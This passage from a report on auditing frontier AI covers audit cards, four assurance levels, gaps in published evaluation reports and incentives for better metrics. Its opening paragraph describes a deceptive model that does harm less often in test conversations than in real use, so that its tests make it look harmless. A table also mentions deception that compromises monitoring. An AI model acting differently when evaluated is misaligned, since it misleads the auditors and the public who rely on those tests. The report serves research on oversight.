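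The correction also cannot remove the bias from evaluation awareness, which Apollo Research (2026) warns could make a deceptive model appear harmless. If such a model did harm in 17% of test conversations and 30% of real ones, experts checking the test conversations would confirm the 17%. To detect the higher rate, the auditor would have to draw both samples from real use, which is usually impossible before release.

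### Audit cards

An auditor who cannot obtain any costly measurements can still tell readers what the audit left out. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard checklist for this, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. It covers six features of an audit:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and what would make the result obsolete
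- how they did it, including how the test relates to the property of interest
- their access to the system, and their computing, time and funding
- how the auditors were chosen and paid
- who reviewed the work, and how others can request corrections

For each feature, the auditors should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and describe the limits of the evidence. The card can be a section of an existing report. Someone reading a report on a cyber test would learn, for example, that the auditors had three days, a filtered version of the model and a cap of 2.5 million tokens, each of which tends to lower the score.

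Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that filling in a card takes time that auditors are already short of, which is hardest on small organisations. They also acknowledge that readers can't easily check what the card says. For instance, an auditor might not know whether the developer supplied the version of the model it promised.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit card describes the conditions of an audit, but readers must judge for themselves how far to rely on the result. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that make this judgement explicit. The table lists the requirements for each level, with paraphrased sample conclusions.

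| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | In three weeks of tests, we found no evidence that this system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
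| 2, moderate | At least several months; grey-box access, samples of logs, computing records, interviews across departments | We reproduced the company's own tests, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in systems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties |
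| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, attestation by hardware, unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues estimated very roughly that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought level 1 was achievable immediately, level 2 by the middle of the year, and the top two levels possibly in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

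The levels are meant to rule out what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an audit is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For example, a public model may be well controlled while an internal version with wider permissions goes untested. A company may also protect its API carefully but leave the weights easy to steal, and a thief could then use the model without the safeguards the auditors tested. The paper argues that such errors are common because it is easy to audit what is most legible instead of what matters most to the risk. A level 1 audit can exclude only a few of them.

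A high level means that the auditor is confident in the conclusion, which could be that a company's safeguards are poor. The levels also depend more on the auditor's access and time than on the quality of the tests. The laboratory trial of novices cost $1.9 million, more than three times the top estimate for a level 1 audit, so an audit at that level would almost certainly rely on written biology questions. Brundage and colleagues separately ask auditors to make sure that their tests measure the right thing, but a reader who sees only the level would not know whether the auditors did.

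METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show how hard it can be to assign a level. The assessors had internal data and interviewed staff, as level 2 requires, but they studied only the speed of AI research. Their work went deeper than a level 1 audit but didn't cover the range of systems and practices that level 2 is supposed to cover.

### What published evaluations disclose

Few evaluation reports describe the conditions that determined what could be measured. Staufer and colleagues read 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside organisations, and scored them from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive) on each part of the audit card. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated and 1.15 for how they did it, but only 0.35 for access and resources. Only seven of the 20 reports included any information about access, computing or time, and each of those scored 1, while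 no report described what would make its result obsolete.

The rules auditors worked under seldom required more. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, only two required or recommended a statement of the auditors' access and resources: the EU's rules (including a draft of its code of practice) and an international scientific report. None of the six company policies did. The sample of reports is small and now dated. The scores measure only how thoroughly each report described the work, so a report that disclosed and justified having no review would have received full marks for review.

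A larger and more recent survey points the same way. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric came with the minimum settings that someone would need to repeat the test:

- 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings, and 95.6% omitted the maximum number of tokens.
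- For tests of agents, every result lacked the limits on the run, such as its budget.
- Where a developer and an outsider had both tested a model on the same benchmark, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders 16.6% of them.

The missing limits matter because a higher token cap can greatly raise a score, as in AISI's cyber tests. The survey may overstate how often settings go unreported, since many of its results came from leaderboards and a developer's own paper may give the missing setting. Still, only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Of the 181 sets of results in which several organisations reported the same metric, 52% differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold.

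Specialists have the same trouble finding out what access auditors had. Charnock and colleagues based their three access levels on public information and warn that companies may give outsiders more or less access than that information suggests.

Some results never become public. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report after the double-blind test of Gemini, and nobody published a safety score, so outsiders learned little about the model.

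Companies also bargain over what assessors may publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over publication, for fear of revealing trade secrets. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the assessors work. Another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk. An honest audit card may therefore lack the details readers most need.

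### Whether disclosure changes what auditors measure

A sceptic could object that none of this reporting makes anyone choose a better metric. An auditor can complete every line of an audit card and still run the same question set as before. Reuel and colleagues give no grades or pass marks because they want to make omissions visible without enforcing a standard. The people who could demand better tests may not notice the omissions. The experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers read evaluation reports only at a high level, and that other auditors use them more.

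New York's hiring audits support the objection. Most of them showed that some applicants' race or sex was unknown, but auditors did not adopt a better metric, because the city's rules prescribe the impact ratio. Similarly, AISI disclosed that it had been unable "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration" of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that this left the public with only OpenAI's word, and that the company had no obligation to act on what evaluators told it.

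The evidence on the other side is weaker. AISI had unusually good access when it tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6. METR has publicly described the limits of its access for some time. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR listed the non-public evidence it had used, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report, and tried to mark each conclusion that depended on such evidence. METR says its assessment of four companies in early 2026 involved more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations. Publicity may have contributed to these improvements, but so may the growing risks and the companies' experience of working with the same assessors. The terms also haven't improved steadily, since a few months later OpenAI still had the right to block some of METR's conclusions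 about GPT-5.6 Sol.

Disclosing what a metric leaves out is more likely to change the metric when the omission has consequences. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards already provide. They also want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A company would then have something to lose by allowing only the cheap test, and might offer a substitute for the access it refuses, such as the extra data or computing that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* treats as a partial replacement. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference set requirements for papers about the safety of the most capable models, which would make publication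 the incentive. Those requirements would not cover the system cards that companies publish themselves.

A rule could also require evaluators to publish a sample of expert verdicts alongside the AI grader's. In the worked example, a company that only has to describe its grader can report a rate of 12%, give or take 0.6 points. If it also had to publish the 200 expert verdicts, any reader could calculate the 17%, and the company would gain little by reporting the lower figure.
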